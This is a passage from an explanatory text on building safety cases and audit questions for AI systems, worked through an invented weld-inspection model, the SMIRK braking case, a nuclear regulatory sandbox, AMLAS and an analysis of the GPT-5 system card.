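A model like the weld reader typically gives each image a score, and somebody chooses the score at which it flags a weld. At the company's setting, the model missed 6 of the 30 flaws and raised 24 false alarms. Suppose that at a more cautious setting it misses only 1 flaw but raises 150 false alarms. Its accuracy drops from 97% to about 85%, so a buyer who compared the two settings by accuracy would choose the more dangerous one.

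For every 10,000 welds in use B, the cautious setting would let 10 dangerous flaws into service instead of 60, but it would send 1,500 sound welds for a second examination instead of 240. The plant would do about 25 extra examinations for each extra flaw it caught. Under ALARP, it could keep the company's setting only by showing that 25 examinations are grossly disproportionate to the benefit of keeping one dangerous flaw out of service, which would be hard to do for a steam pipe.

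False alarms can also make a system less safe. Half of the flagged welds are sound at the company's setting, and five out of six are sound at the cautious setting. An examiner who keeps finding nothing may stop looking carefully, and the arithmetic holds only if the examiner misses no flaws. In other systems a false alarm can cause an accident directly, as when a car brakes hard for a shadow and the lorry behind runs into it.

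Choosing the setting is therefore a safety decision, even if it looks like a minor software option. The top claim should state the setting along with the version number.

### A target for the weld example

The plant now replaces its placeholder with a target. The whole inspection, people and model together, may miss no more than 1 in 100 rejectable defects, which the earlier claims called dangerous flaws. Every 10,000 welds contain 300 such defects, so no more than 3 of those may enter service.

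In use A, the inspectors miss 30 of the 300 defects, so the model has to catch at least 27 of those 30, which are probably the hardest to see. In use B, the model itself may miss only 3 of the 300. It misses 60 at the company's setting and 10 at the cautious one, so use B fails the target at both settings.

To see what the target means for a worker, suppose each defect in service has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a burst in any year, and a burst has a 1 in 300 chance of killing a given worker. Three defects then give that worker a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year, which is in HSE's tolerable region. With no inspection at all, 300 defects would give a chance of 1 in 1,000, which only just reaches HSE's limit for workers. The fixed limit alone would hardly require this plant to inspect its welds, so the stricter target has to come from ALARP. Setting that target involves judgement, and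 another plant might reasonably choose 1 in 200.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between how safe a system is and how confident anyone can be that it is that safe. The plant therefore also has to decide how sure it wants to be that the inspection meets the target. It will need more test welds for 95% confidence than for 80%.

### Who sets the level

Here the plant set its own target, although its workers would be the ones near a burst pipe. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, raised the wider issue in his 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, subtitled "What is our society willing to pay for safety?"

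Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Starr's work to distinguish estimating the size of a risk, which is a job for experts, from deciding whether people should have to bear it, which is a matter of public policy. In Starr's view, a technologist's role in a democracy ends with the estimate. Starr nevertheless recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, arguing that people normally accept this level of risk in everyday life. HSE's limit for the public is the same.

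HSE first published guidelines on tolerable risk because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended it in 1986. Layfield wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion. The public sometimes wants more protection than HSE's figures alone would require. For example, after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, a public consultation supported licensing for adventure centres, even though deaths had been rare.

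Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over both jobs. Governments haven't agreed on tolerable levels of risk for AI, so developers set their own and justify them by the need to stay ahead of China. One of their examples is a Google DeepMind safety framework that uses a safety case to set a target. A safety case should instead show that a system meets a target that has already been set. They also criticise claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because such claims define neither the catastrophe nor an acceptable probability.

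They are right that the numbers are missing, but this weakens their further charge that developers are lowering established thresholds, because nobody can show that a threshold without a number is lower than HSE's. Their evidence better supports the complaint that the public has no figure to dispute. Developers could reply that nobody knows how to calculate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, and that someone has to choose a threshold while governments deliberate. That is a fair defence of a provisional threshold, but it doesn't justify letting the company that sells the model make the final decision.

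### "Better than a human"

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that assessors should hold AI systems to the same kind of risk limits as other safety-critical technology, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. They therefore reject the standard that an AI system must do at least as well as the average person who does the job now.

The best reply is that keeping AI out of a job leaves people with the risk they already have. Suppose a small hospital has no radiologist at night. The junior doctor on duty misses 15 of every 100 brain bleeds on scans, and a model would miss 8. If the hospital rejects the model because its target is at most 2 misses, its patients are left with the junior doctor. The model may miss different bleeds from the doctor, but the hospital can still count how many patients are harmed by each one's misses.

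HSE's framework also considers the benefits people would lose by avoiding a risk. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year, but it saves many more lives by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. Benefits can justify a risk in the tolerable region, but not normally one above the upper limit. People may also demand that AI systems be safer than humans. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers, which would make being as safe as a human driver a poor basis for approving driverless cars.

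A comparison with human performance also has to specify which human. If the hospital's daytime radiologist misses 4 bleeds in 100, the model that helps patients at night would harm patients if it replaced that radiologist during the day. The average driver is an odd standard because the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted. A self-driving car could be safer than that average and still be more dangerous than a sober, rested driver.

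Differences between test and working conditions can also bias the comparison. An inspector at the plant can ask how a weld was made or order another radiograph. A test that uses only stored image files removes those advantages and may make the model look better than it would at work.

Even when the comparison is fair, a model that does better than inspectors on average can leave one group worse off. Suppose that 240 of the plant's 300 defects are in thin pipe and 60 are in thick pipe. Inspectors miss one in ten of each, which is 24 in thin pipe and 6 in thick pipe. A later version of the model misses 6 in thin pipe and 18 in thick pipe. The total falls from 30 to 24, but the number missed in thick pipe triples. If the thick pipe carries high-pressure steam past one maintenance crew, that crew is in more danger than before.

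HSE met the same problem with domestic gas. In the late 1990s the average risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, within the broadly acceptable region. But tenants, often young people, faced a greater risk where landlords skipped simple safety checks, so HSE took enforcement action despite the low average. The plant can protect its maintenance crew by requiring the inspection to meet the 1 in 100 target for thick pipe and thin pipe separately.

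## Breaking the claim into smaller claims

The plant wants its inspection to miss no more than 1 in 100 rejectable defects. No single test can establish that, because the result depends on the inspectors, the model, the examination of flagged welds and how these fit together. An assessor therefore needs subclaims, which are narrower claims that somebody can check one at a time. The assessor also needs a side-claim, which explains why the subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them.

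Side-claims are easy to overlook. The kettle calculation lacked one, that the switch and the cutout fail independently.

### Five ways to break down a claim

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree that runs from the top claim down to the evidence. A common notation is claims-arguments-evidence, or CAE. Engineers writing early cases could connect a claim to its subclaims in any way they liked. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) analysed real cases and derived a set of standard steps from them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) lists five, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

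| Step | What it does | Example | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The weld inspection is safe enough" becomes "it misses no more than 1 in 100 rejectable defects" | An inspection that meets this limit is safe enough |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | "The model reads hospital B's scans accurately" becomes "it reads hospital A's scans accurately" | The hospitals' patients and scanners don't differ in any way that affects the model |
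| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | "The delivery robot avoids people" becomes "it avoids them by day" and "it avoids them by night" | Day and night cover all the robot's working hours |
| Calculation or proof | Works out a value from other values | A robot moving at 2 metres a second takes half a second to detect a person and 1.5 metres to brake, so it stops within 2.5 metres | There is no other delay before the brakes act |
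| Evidence incorporation | Supports a claim directly with evidence | A test log supports "the model flagged 24 of the 30 flawed welds" | The log is an accurate record of tests on this version |

The delivery robot shows how a side-claim can fail. It may avoid people in every test at noon and midnight, but the low sun at dusk may still blind its camera.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual order of the steps. Concretion comes near the top of the argument, where claims are vague. Substitution then leads from general descriptions of the system to the equipment itself. Decomposition and calculation can come anywhere, and evidence comes at the bottom.

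Using evidence usually takes two steps. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) distinguishes a measured claim, which describes the evidence, from a useful claim, which states what the evidence means. "The model flagged 24 of the 30 flawed welds in the test set" is a measured claim, and "The model will flag four in five of the flawed welds at this plant" is a useful claim. The two sound alike, so a reader can easily infer the second from the first without asking whether the test images resemble the plant's welds.

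In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby want the subclaims and the side-claim together to guarantee the claim above them. In their view, if they only make that claim likely, either the reasoning is wrong or a subclaim is missing. Most safety arguments can still only make their conclusions probable, but this rule moves the uncertainty into the evidence and the side-claims, where an assessor can see it. The robot's makers would have to write down that day and night cover all its working hours, and somebody might then ask whether that includes dusk. For early designs, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest marking a known gap with an unsupported side-claim that amounts to "something missing here".

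Substitution makes this rule especially hard to follow. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues require the substitute to be equivalent to the original. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which deals with arguments that a model can't help with cyberattacks, requires only that the new claim be similar and easier to assess. Goemans and colleagues made this kind of substitution when they used practice exercises to test whether a model could help a novice attack infrastructure. The looser definition is more realistic for such models, but whoever writes the side-claim then has to explain why the differences between an exercise and an attack don't matter.

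The other main notation is Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which grew out of Tim Kelly's doctoral work at the University of York. Version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its rules. GSN calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions". It has no exact equivalent of the side-claim, but an author can put the same reasoning in its symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Giving a reason for each step matters more than the choice of notation.

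### A mock case from the nuclear industry

Nuclear regulators have tried these steps on a use of AI much like the weld example. ONR and Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes a 2023 exercise in which regulators and companies discussed how someone might justify two proposed uses of AI. In one, AI would help find defects in a plant's structures. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, had about a 90% chance of detecting a defect. The AI might only recommend items to inspect, or it might act as a supervisor, in which case nobody would inspect the items it ruled out.

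Adelard wrote a mock case for the discussion. Its top claim is that "System S is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound". Nobody can test that directly, so the case substitutes the claim that the system meets a set of requirements. The side-claim is that a system that meets the requirements is acceptable in all three respects. To support the side-claim, the case claims that the requirements are sufficiently defined, and divides this into three claims, about safety, security and environmental impact. It also divides the claim that the system meets its requirements into one about the system as first installed and one about its future.

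This structure works for almost any system, but it can fail in several places, most obviously at the side-claim. To support a side-claim of this kind, Bloomfield and colleagues ask for evidence that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Suppose the weld plant requires the model to flag 99 in 100 rejectable defects. The requirement isn't well-defined until the plant says what counts as rejectable. The set of requirements is incomplete if none covers image files that the software can't read, because the software might treat the weld as unflagged and the plant would release it. The requirement isn't valid if the plant's definition of a rejectable defect leaves out a type of crack that can burst a pipe.

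The division over time has a less obvious weakness. Adelard's diagram divides the claim that the system meets its requirements into present and future, but it doesn't divide the side-claim that meeting them makes the system safe. Suppose that in its third year the plant raises the steam pressure, so that smaller flaws become dangerous. The model may still meet every requirement, but meeting them no longer makes the pipes safe. The participants in the exercise expected changes like this, listing ageing components, shifts in an organisation's culture and changing attitudes to which defects are tolerable. The side-claim therefore needs its own claim about the future.

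Safety and security requirements can also conflict. If a security rule locks the screen after two minutes, an inspector studying a difficult radiograph may never see the model's flag. Someone who checked each set of requirements separately could miss this conflict.

ONR and the Environment Agency found that an AI system needs a separate hazard analysis for each way of deploying it, though their findings are not formal regulatory positions. An AI system that only recommends inspections can waste an inspector's time, but one that supervises inspections can also stop an inspector from looking at a cracked component.

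### Finding subclaims by looking for hazards

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. For each hazard, engineers write a requirement, and the safety case needs a subclaim that the system meets it. There are several methods of hazard analysis, and they tend to find different hazards.

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through its possible causes. Suppose the unwanted event in use A is that a defective weld enters service. The radiograph might not show the defect, the inspector and the model might both miss it, or the second examiner might dismiss the model's flag. Someone might also release the weld before anyone has read the radiograph. The plant needs a subclaim about each cause.

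Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction. Engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects. If the X-ray tube weakens, for example, the images lose contrast and the model may miss faint cracks. The plant could then require a daily check of the tube.

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to look for hazards in how people and equipment control a process. They consider an action, such as releasing a weld, and ask when taking it or not taking it would be dangerous. They also ask whether it could come too early, too late or in the wrong order, stop too soon, or go on too long. At the plant, the inspector might release a weld while the model is still processing the image. An analysis of failing parts might miss this hazard because the inspector, the model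 and the release software would all be working as designed.

A hazard analysis can also reveal where one part of a system depends on assumptions about another. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area. If it uses an infrared camera, it can detect only workers whose body heat shows through their clothes. The company that installs it may therefore have to restrict what its workers wear. Adler and Klaes propose recording how engineers derived such assumptions, for instance from a fault tree, so that an auditor can check whether any are missing.

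Khlaaf objects to using fault trees and FMEA to assess AI. Engineers developed these methods for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. A valve maker can test a thousand valves and count how many stick. Software fails because of its design, so a model that misses a certain kind of crack will probably miss the next crack of that kind too. Khlaaf adds that examining how individual parts fail doesn't reveal hazards that emerge from the system as a whole. Lee and colleagues point out that both methods suit systems with precise specifications, whereas developers discover many of an AI system's abilities only after training it.

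The objection is strongest against the numbers in a fault tree. An engineer who gives the model a single failure rate treats each miss as random, although the rate depends on which cracks turn up. Even without the rate, the tree shows that the plant needs a subclaim about defects that both the inspector and the model miss. Adler and Klaes use fault trees in much this way.

Khlaaf's point about system-level hazards is harder to answer because it affects the side-claim. When a safety case has one subclaim for each hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby require a side-claim that the engineers have identified all the hazards and considered them individually and in combination. They suggest supporting it with evidence that the engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method. But if the accepted methods miss hazards typical of AI, applying them diligently isn't enough. A team assessing AI should therefore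 also use a method such as STPA, though even then it can't be sure that its list of hazards is complete.

### From the system to the AI component

Once engineers have requirements for the whole system, they must decide what the AI component has to do to help meet them. A widely used method for this is AMLAS, from the University of York. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) takes the system's safety requirements as its starting point and has six stages:

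1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the AI component must help to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into requirements that developers can test on a model, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. **Data.** They specify and collect data for development, internal testing and final verification, and argue that the data are good enough.
4. **Learning.** Developers train the model and check it on the internal test data.
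5. **Verification.** Testers check the model on data that had no influence on its training.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the system and check that the whole system meets its safety requirements.

Stages two to six each produce an argument that becomes part of the component's safety case. If a model fails verification, the team may return to an earlier stage to collect more data, retrain the model or reconsider the requirements. Reconsidering the requirements is the riskiest choice. For example, if a weld inspection model can't reach the required detection rate, the plant can lower that rate only if it shows that the inspection as a whole would still meet its target.

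The method has changed little since 2021. In August 2026, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page still described six stages and didn't mention a second version. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, describes the method using the example of an object detector for a self-driving car.

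Habli and colleagues use AMLAS as one part of a larger safety case and apply it to models trained for a specific purpose, such as recognising pedestrians. For general-purpose models they have a separate argument based on capability tests, independent audits and attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. AMLAS would therefore be a better fit for the weld model than for a chatbot. But it doesn't test whether the system requirements were right, so an error in them will pass through all six stages.

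### A complete example: the braking system SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes what the team believed was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians. It runs only in a simulator, and the team warns against ever using it in a real vehicle. Its image detector, YOLOv5, is now several generations old, but the case is still useful because the team published the software and the whole safety argument.

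SMIRK has deliberately easy operating conditions. The simulated car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a rural single-lane road, in clear daylight and without other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector. If the detector recognises a pedestrian, another model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If both checks pass, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

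SMIRK's main safety requirement is that it shall brake automatically "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team found two hazards, one for each way the system can violate this requirement. It can miss a pedestrian, which may be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It can also brake for no reason, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

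The team therefore divided the system requirement into two requirements for the AI component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject false detections that don't resemble the training data. The team then set measurable limits for objects that the radar reports:

- The component identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
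- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
- It locates pedestrians within 80 metres to within 50 centimetres.
- It processes at least 10 images a second.

Some of these numbers follow from the operating conditions. At 70 kilometres per hour, for example, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range. The 93% has a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then validated it in a feasibility analysis and system tests. In their stated rationale, they don't derive it from a tolerable collision rate, which a carmaker would have to do before claiming that the car is safe enough.

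The limit for sequences matters because a miss in one image may be harmless if the component recognises the pedestrian in the next. Suppose the component misses a pedestrian in 7% of images, and each miss is independent of the others. It would miss the pedestrian in two or more images in about 4% of five-image sequences, so it would fail the 99% requirement. With the same miss rate per image, but with misses in unbroken runs, it might miss the pedestrian in all five images in 7% of sequences. The car would then travel almost 10 metres without recognising the pedestrian.

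The team also required the component to recognise pedestrians of any size or appearance, in any upright pose. It added the size and appearance requirements only because of a formal review of the specification by people from the participating organisations. The requirements still exclude people sitting or lying on the road, so a claim that SMIRK meets them doesn't cover a pedestrian who has fallen.

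AMLAS required 34 separate documents, data sets and other items, and Borg and colleagues concluded that they had enough evidence for the AI component. They also found that the safety case was large even for these narrow operating conditions. The check that images resemble the training data was so unreliable for close-up images that the team used it only for objects at least 10 metres away. At shorter distances, SMIRK lacks one of its protections against ghost braking.

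The simulator also limited what the team could learn about ghost braking. The objects SMIRK had to reject were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and Borg and colleagues warn that synthetic data particularly limit the validity of such negative examples. Rejecting these shapes is only weak evidence that the system would reject real objects such as deer.

The safety case covers only the AI component. A claim that the car brakes for pedestrians also needs subclaims about the radar and the brakes. If the radar fails to detect a child, the software never sends an image to the detector, so even a perfect detector would not help.

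### Subclaims for the weld example

The plant can now divide its own top claim. Earlier, the inspectors missed one defect in ten. Suppose a new trial shows that they miss only 5 in 100. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Out of 1,000 rejectable defects, the inspectors miss 50, and the target allows only 10 to enter service. In use A, the model therefore has to catch at least 40 of the 50, or 80%. The plant needs three subclaims:

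1. When they work with the model, the inspectors miss no more than 5 in 100 rejectable defects.
2. The model flags at least 80% of the defects that the inspectors miss.
3. The second examination confirms every defect that the model flags.

The side-claim is that a defect can't enter service in any other way. This is false if some cracks leave no mark on a radiograph. The plant would then need either another test for those cracks, such as ultrasound, or a narrower top claim. The subclaims also leave no margin. If the second examiner dismisses 2 of the 40 flagged defects as false alarms, 12 defects enter service and the top claim is false.

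Now suppose the company retrains its model and reports that the new version misses only 5 in 100 of all defects. Its salesperson multiplies the two miss rates, 5% and 5%, and says that the inspector and the model together will miss 0.25% of defects, a quarter of the limit. This is correct only if the model is no more likely to miss a defect that the inspector has missed than any other defect. The correct calculation is:

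> share missed by both = share missed by the inspector × share of those that the model also misses

If the model misses 40% of the defects that the inspectors miss, the result is 5% × 40%, or 2%. That is eight times the salesperson's figure and twice the limit, so the top claim is false.

The model can miss 40% of the defects that the inspectors missed and still miss only 5% overall. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 defects are faint and 900 are easy to see. The inspectors miss 45 of the faint ones and 5 of the others, and so does the model. Even if they err independently within each group, the model will miss about 45% of the 45 faint defects that the inspectors missed, which is about 20 defects, or 2% of the total. This can happen without the inspectors and the model influencing each other, as long as both are more likely to miss the same defects.

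Training can increase the overlap. If inspectors labelled the training images, they will have marked some images of faint defects as sound, and the model may have learned to pass such defects. Given the two 5% miss rates, the model could catch all, some or none of the 50 defects that the inspectors miss, so the plant has to test the model on defects that its inspectors have missed.

The requirement to catch 80% of defects applies only to those that inspectors miss. In the example, the model catches 60% of those and fails, but a buyer who sees that it catches 95% of all defects could think it passes.

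Assessors face a similar question when they combine their confidence in several subclaims. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence levels only if the subclaims are independent. Wrongly assuming independence usually matters less here. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of three subclaims that together guarantee the top claim, multiplying gives about 86%. Even if the subclaims aren't independent, the assessor can be at least 85% sure of the top claim, because the three 5% doubts add up to at most 15%.

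In use B, there is no inspector's miss rate to multiply by the model's, so the model alone has to meet the limit of 1 in 100. The retrained version misses five times as many defects as the limit allows. The limit may still be achievable. In 2022, Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, depending on the task. But those rates count all errors, while the plant's limit applies only to missed defects.

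Participants in the nuclear exercise doubted that anyone could yet support a numerical claim about an AI component, and ONR and the Environment Agency worry that reliability figures could encourage the wrong behaviour. The plant needs such a figure in both uses, but an error would do more damage in use B. If the model stopped flagging anything, the inspectors in use A would still catch 95 in 100 defects, whereas in use B the plant would release every defective weld.

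## Turning claims into audit questions

The plant now has three subclaims about its inspection, and a side-claim that no defect can enter service in any other way. To check them, an assessor needs audit questions, whose answers would count for or against a particular subclaim. "Is the model accurate?" is too vague to be an audit question, because a yes would not settle any of the subclaims.

### From a subclaim to a question

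To check the subclaim that the model flags at least 80% of the defects that inspectors miss, the assessor has to settle what "flags" means. The model might flag a weld because of a harmless scratch when there is a crack at the other end of the image. The second examiner would look at the scratch, find nothing wrong and release the weld. The software would have logged a flag on a defective weld, but the crack would still have been missed. The plant should therefore count a flag only if it marks the defect.

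The assessor also decides what would show the subclaim to be false. In the last set of invented figures, the inspectors miss 50 of every 1,000 defects, so the subclaim is false if the model flags fewer than 40 of those 50. Writing down the threshold of 40 before opening the test report helps, because someone who first reads that the model flagged 37 may decide that this is close enough.

The next step is to look for evidence. The company reports that its retrained model catches 95 in 100 defects, but that figure covers all defects, including the easy ones. There is a worse problem if the company relied on inspectors' verdicts to decide which welds were defective. Every defect the inspectors missed would then be recorded as a sound weld, and the model would be marked wrong for flagging it. No amount of such data could test the subclaim. The plant needs welds whose condition has been established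 another way, for instance by ultrasound or by cutting them open.

The evidence must also cover the version and use named in the claim. The report describes the retrained model, but the plant's top claim names version 3.2. The test images also came from other plants. After their exercise with the nuclear industry, ONR and the Environment Agency advised operators who move an AI system to a new operation to assume that its existing training data are no longer adequate. The same caution applies to test data.

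Finally, the assessor asks who produced the evidence. Here it was the company, which earns money if the plant buys the model. Its figures may still be right, but the assessor should ask for the individual images and verdicts and recount them.

### What makes a question usable

A usable audit question specifies the subclaim it tests, the record to inspect, what counts as an acceptable answer, and what happens if the answer is unacceptable. "Are the test data adequate?" specifies none of these. A better version would be "According to the ultrasound trial records, did the model flag at least 40 of the 50 defects that inspectors had missed? If not, the plant will not rely on it as a second reader."

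It is easy to state a threshold and leave out the consequence of crossing it. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, proposes a method for reviewing what AI developers publish and points out that a threshold without a consequence only describes a model. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American advocacy group, lists possible consequences of assessment against a defined standard, such as compulsory repairs or exclusion from the market.

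Even a genuine record may cover less than it seems to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a register of 3,413 public addresses whose contents a program had read and logged. The register's operator excluded 82 of them because the readings might have been incomplete. In 74 of those cases, the program had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. These records described only the beginning of a file, although nobody had tampered with them. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. At the weld plant, an assessor who sees "all images processed" should ask whether that includes the files the software couldn't open.

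The table below applies this to the weld example. It includes some narrower subclaims that the plant's original three depend on. All the figures are invented.

| Question | Subclaim | Evidence sought | Answer that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do inspectors become less careful once they know the model will check their work? | Working with the model, inspectors miss no more than 5 in 100 defects | A trial with known defects, after several months of working with the model | They miss more than 5 in 100 |
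| How many of the defects that inspectors missed did the model flag? | The model flags at least 80% of them | Results for welds that inspectors passed and ultrasound showed to be defective | Fewer than 80% |
| Did each flag mark the defect itself? | The flags lead the second examiner to the defects | Flagged images compared with the known position of each defect | Flags on defective welds mark harmless scratches |
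| Is the installed model the one the company tested, at the same setting? | The test results describe the installed model | Version and setting in the plant's software and in the test report | Either one differs |
| Do the test images match the plant's pipes and X-ray equipment? | The test results apply to this plant | Steel, wall thickness and detector for each test image | No images of pipe under 10 mm thick, though the plant has some |
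| Does the second examiner ever dismiss a real defect? | The second examination confirms every flagged defect | Known defects mixed in with the flagged welds without the examiner's knowledge | One dismissed defect |
| Do some defects leave no mark on the radiograph? | Every rejectable defect is visible in the image | Ultrasound on a sample of welds that passed inspection | A rejectable defect that the image doesn't show |
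| Can a weld enter service before the model has read its image? | The plant releases no weld without a completed reading | Release times compared with the model's log | One weld released early, or after the software failed to open its file |
| Does each image show the weld named in its file? | No weld passes on the strength of another weld's image | Marks on the pipe compared with file names | One mismatch |
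| In use B, how many of all the defects does the model miss? | The model alone misses no more than 1 in 100 | Results for known defects from this plant, including faint ones | More than 1 in 100 |

The company's own report already suggests that the answer to the last question will be bad, so an assessor who asks it early can save the plant an expensive trial.

The subclaim about the second examination covers every flagged defect, so dismissing even one refutes it. Few human examiners could meet that standard for long. The plant could allow some errors instead, but only if another part of the inspection does better than required. If the model flags 45 of the 50 defects that inspectors miss, 5 enter service unflagged. The limit is 10 in every 1,000, so the second examiner could dismiss 5 of the 45 and the inspection would still meet its target.

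Other bad answers have different consequences. If the installed version differs from the tested one, the model may still be good, but the plant has to repeat the test before relying on it. If someone has released a weld without a completed reading, the plant has to find and inspect that weld.

### Ready-made questions

Assessors can usually start from an existing list. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, contains long lists of prompts, which are topics to consider when writing a safety case. Writers must address some prompts, may set others aside if they explain why, and can treat the rest as suggestions. The lists record what other engineers have learned, often from failures. Many prompts concern vehicles, so assessors of a weld plant could use those about sensors and software updates but would get little from those about road users.

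Chemical engineers use hazard and operability studies, or HAZOP, to look for hazards without needing a list of past failures. A team goes through a process step by step and combines each step with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "part of" and "other than". For example, "flow" and "reverse" lead the team to ask what happens if a liquid runs backwards through a pipe. At the weld plant, "image" and "other than" lead the team to ask whether an image shows a different weld. Guidewords suit new technology because using them requires few assumptions about it. But they also provide no knowledge of AI, so a team that has never heard of a model learning its labellers' mistakes is unlikely to think of that problem.

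ONR publishes safety principles and assessment guides that its inspectors use to examine an operator's safety case. For computer-based safety systems, the guidance has two "legs": the operator has to show that the developers worked to a high standard, and then support this with independent checks of the finished product. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report written to advise the regulator, found the principles strong, but also found that inspectors would need further interpretation and reasoning to apply the guidance to machine learning. The second leg is easier to apply, since an inspector can ask for an independent test of a trained model without knowing how it produces its outputs.

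*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) gave AI companies an early method for internal audits. A company's auditors go through five stages before launch: scoping, mapping the people and processes involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflection. Scoping includes an ethical review of the intended use, so the auditors can question whether the company should build the product at all. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives outside assessors interview questions for each group of people responsible for a system, and a rubric for rating both the development process and its results.

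### How a list turns into box-ticking

Suppose the weld plant's assessor asks, "Of the defects that inspectors missed, how many did the model flag?" The next year, a colleague shortens this to "Has the company tested the model on difficult defects?", and the year after, the form just has a box marked "Test report attached". The company could tick that box by attaching its report on all defects. Each change made the form quicker to complete, but the form no longer states the subclaim or what answer would be acceptable.

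Safety standards have a similar weakness, since they seldom state why the evidence they require should be enough. Adler and Klaes warn that the unstated argument may rest on assumptions that no longer hold. Their example is the assumption that safety functions are fairly simple, which was reasonable for an emergency stop but not for a robot that has to work out how to steer around a cyclist.

A total score can also hide a bad answer. Samadi scores a document in eight categories that add up to 100 points, with the most points, 18, going to safeguards and the risk that remains after them. A document that says nothing on that subject could still score 82. Samadi reports confidence in the evidence separately and stresses that the score measures the document's quality, not the model's safety. Even so, a buyer comparing two totals could easily overlook that omission.

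Lists are still useful because people forget things. The SMIRK braking system's developers added requirements about pedestrians' size and appearance only after a formal review. An assessor can get this benefit and avoid much of the danger by deriving questions from the claims first and consulting a list afterwards. If a prompt on the list matches none of the subclaims, either it doesn't apply or the safety case has a gap, and the assessor has to work out which.

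### What the GPT-5 system card left implicit

An assessor can also work backwards from a published document to the requirements behind it. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues did this with the GPT-5 system card, a document of about 60 pages that OpenAI published with the model in August 2025. They describe the work in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, a paper for the 2026 requirements engineering workshop MoDRE.

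Two annotators collected every statement about what the model could or couldn't do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. They then worked out which requirement each statement seemed meant to satisfy, and a third expert helped settle doubtful cases. Just collecting the claims took about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. They found 74 claims and inferred 22 requirements that the card had left implicit.

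Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned the requirement that GPT-5 have little or no chemical or biological capability, and only one concerned fairness. For fairness, the card gave the raw results of a bias benchmark without defining the term or specifying the groups concerned. On users' emotional dependence on the model, the card described an intention to do research, so the annotators had no result to check.

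Even the best-supported requirement was weaker on chemical capability than on biological capability. The chemical argument rested on one threshold assessment and on safeguards, while the biological argument had three further lines of support. Half of the evidence for the requirement concerned safeguards, so a failure in the safeguards would weaken both arguments.

An assessor could turn these gaps into audit questions for OpenAI, such as which groups GPT-5 should treat equally and what benchmark score would have been too poor for release. Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models, for example by requiring fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). For these, the assessor would have to ask whether the earlier models were safe enough to serve as a baseline.

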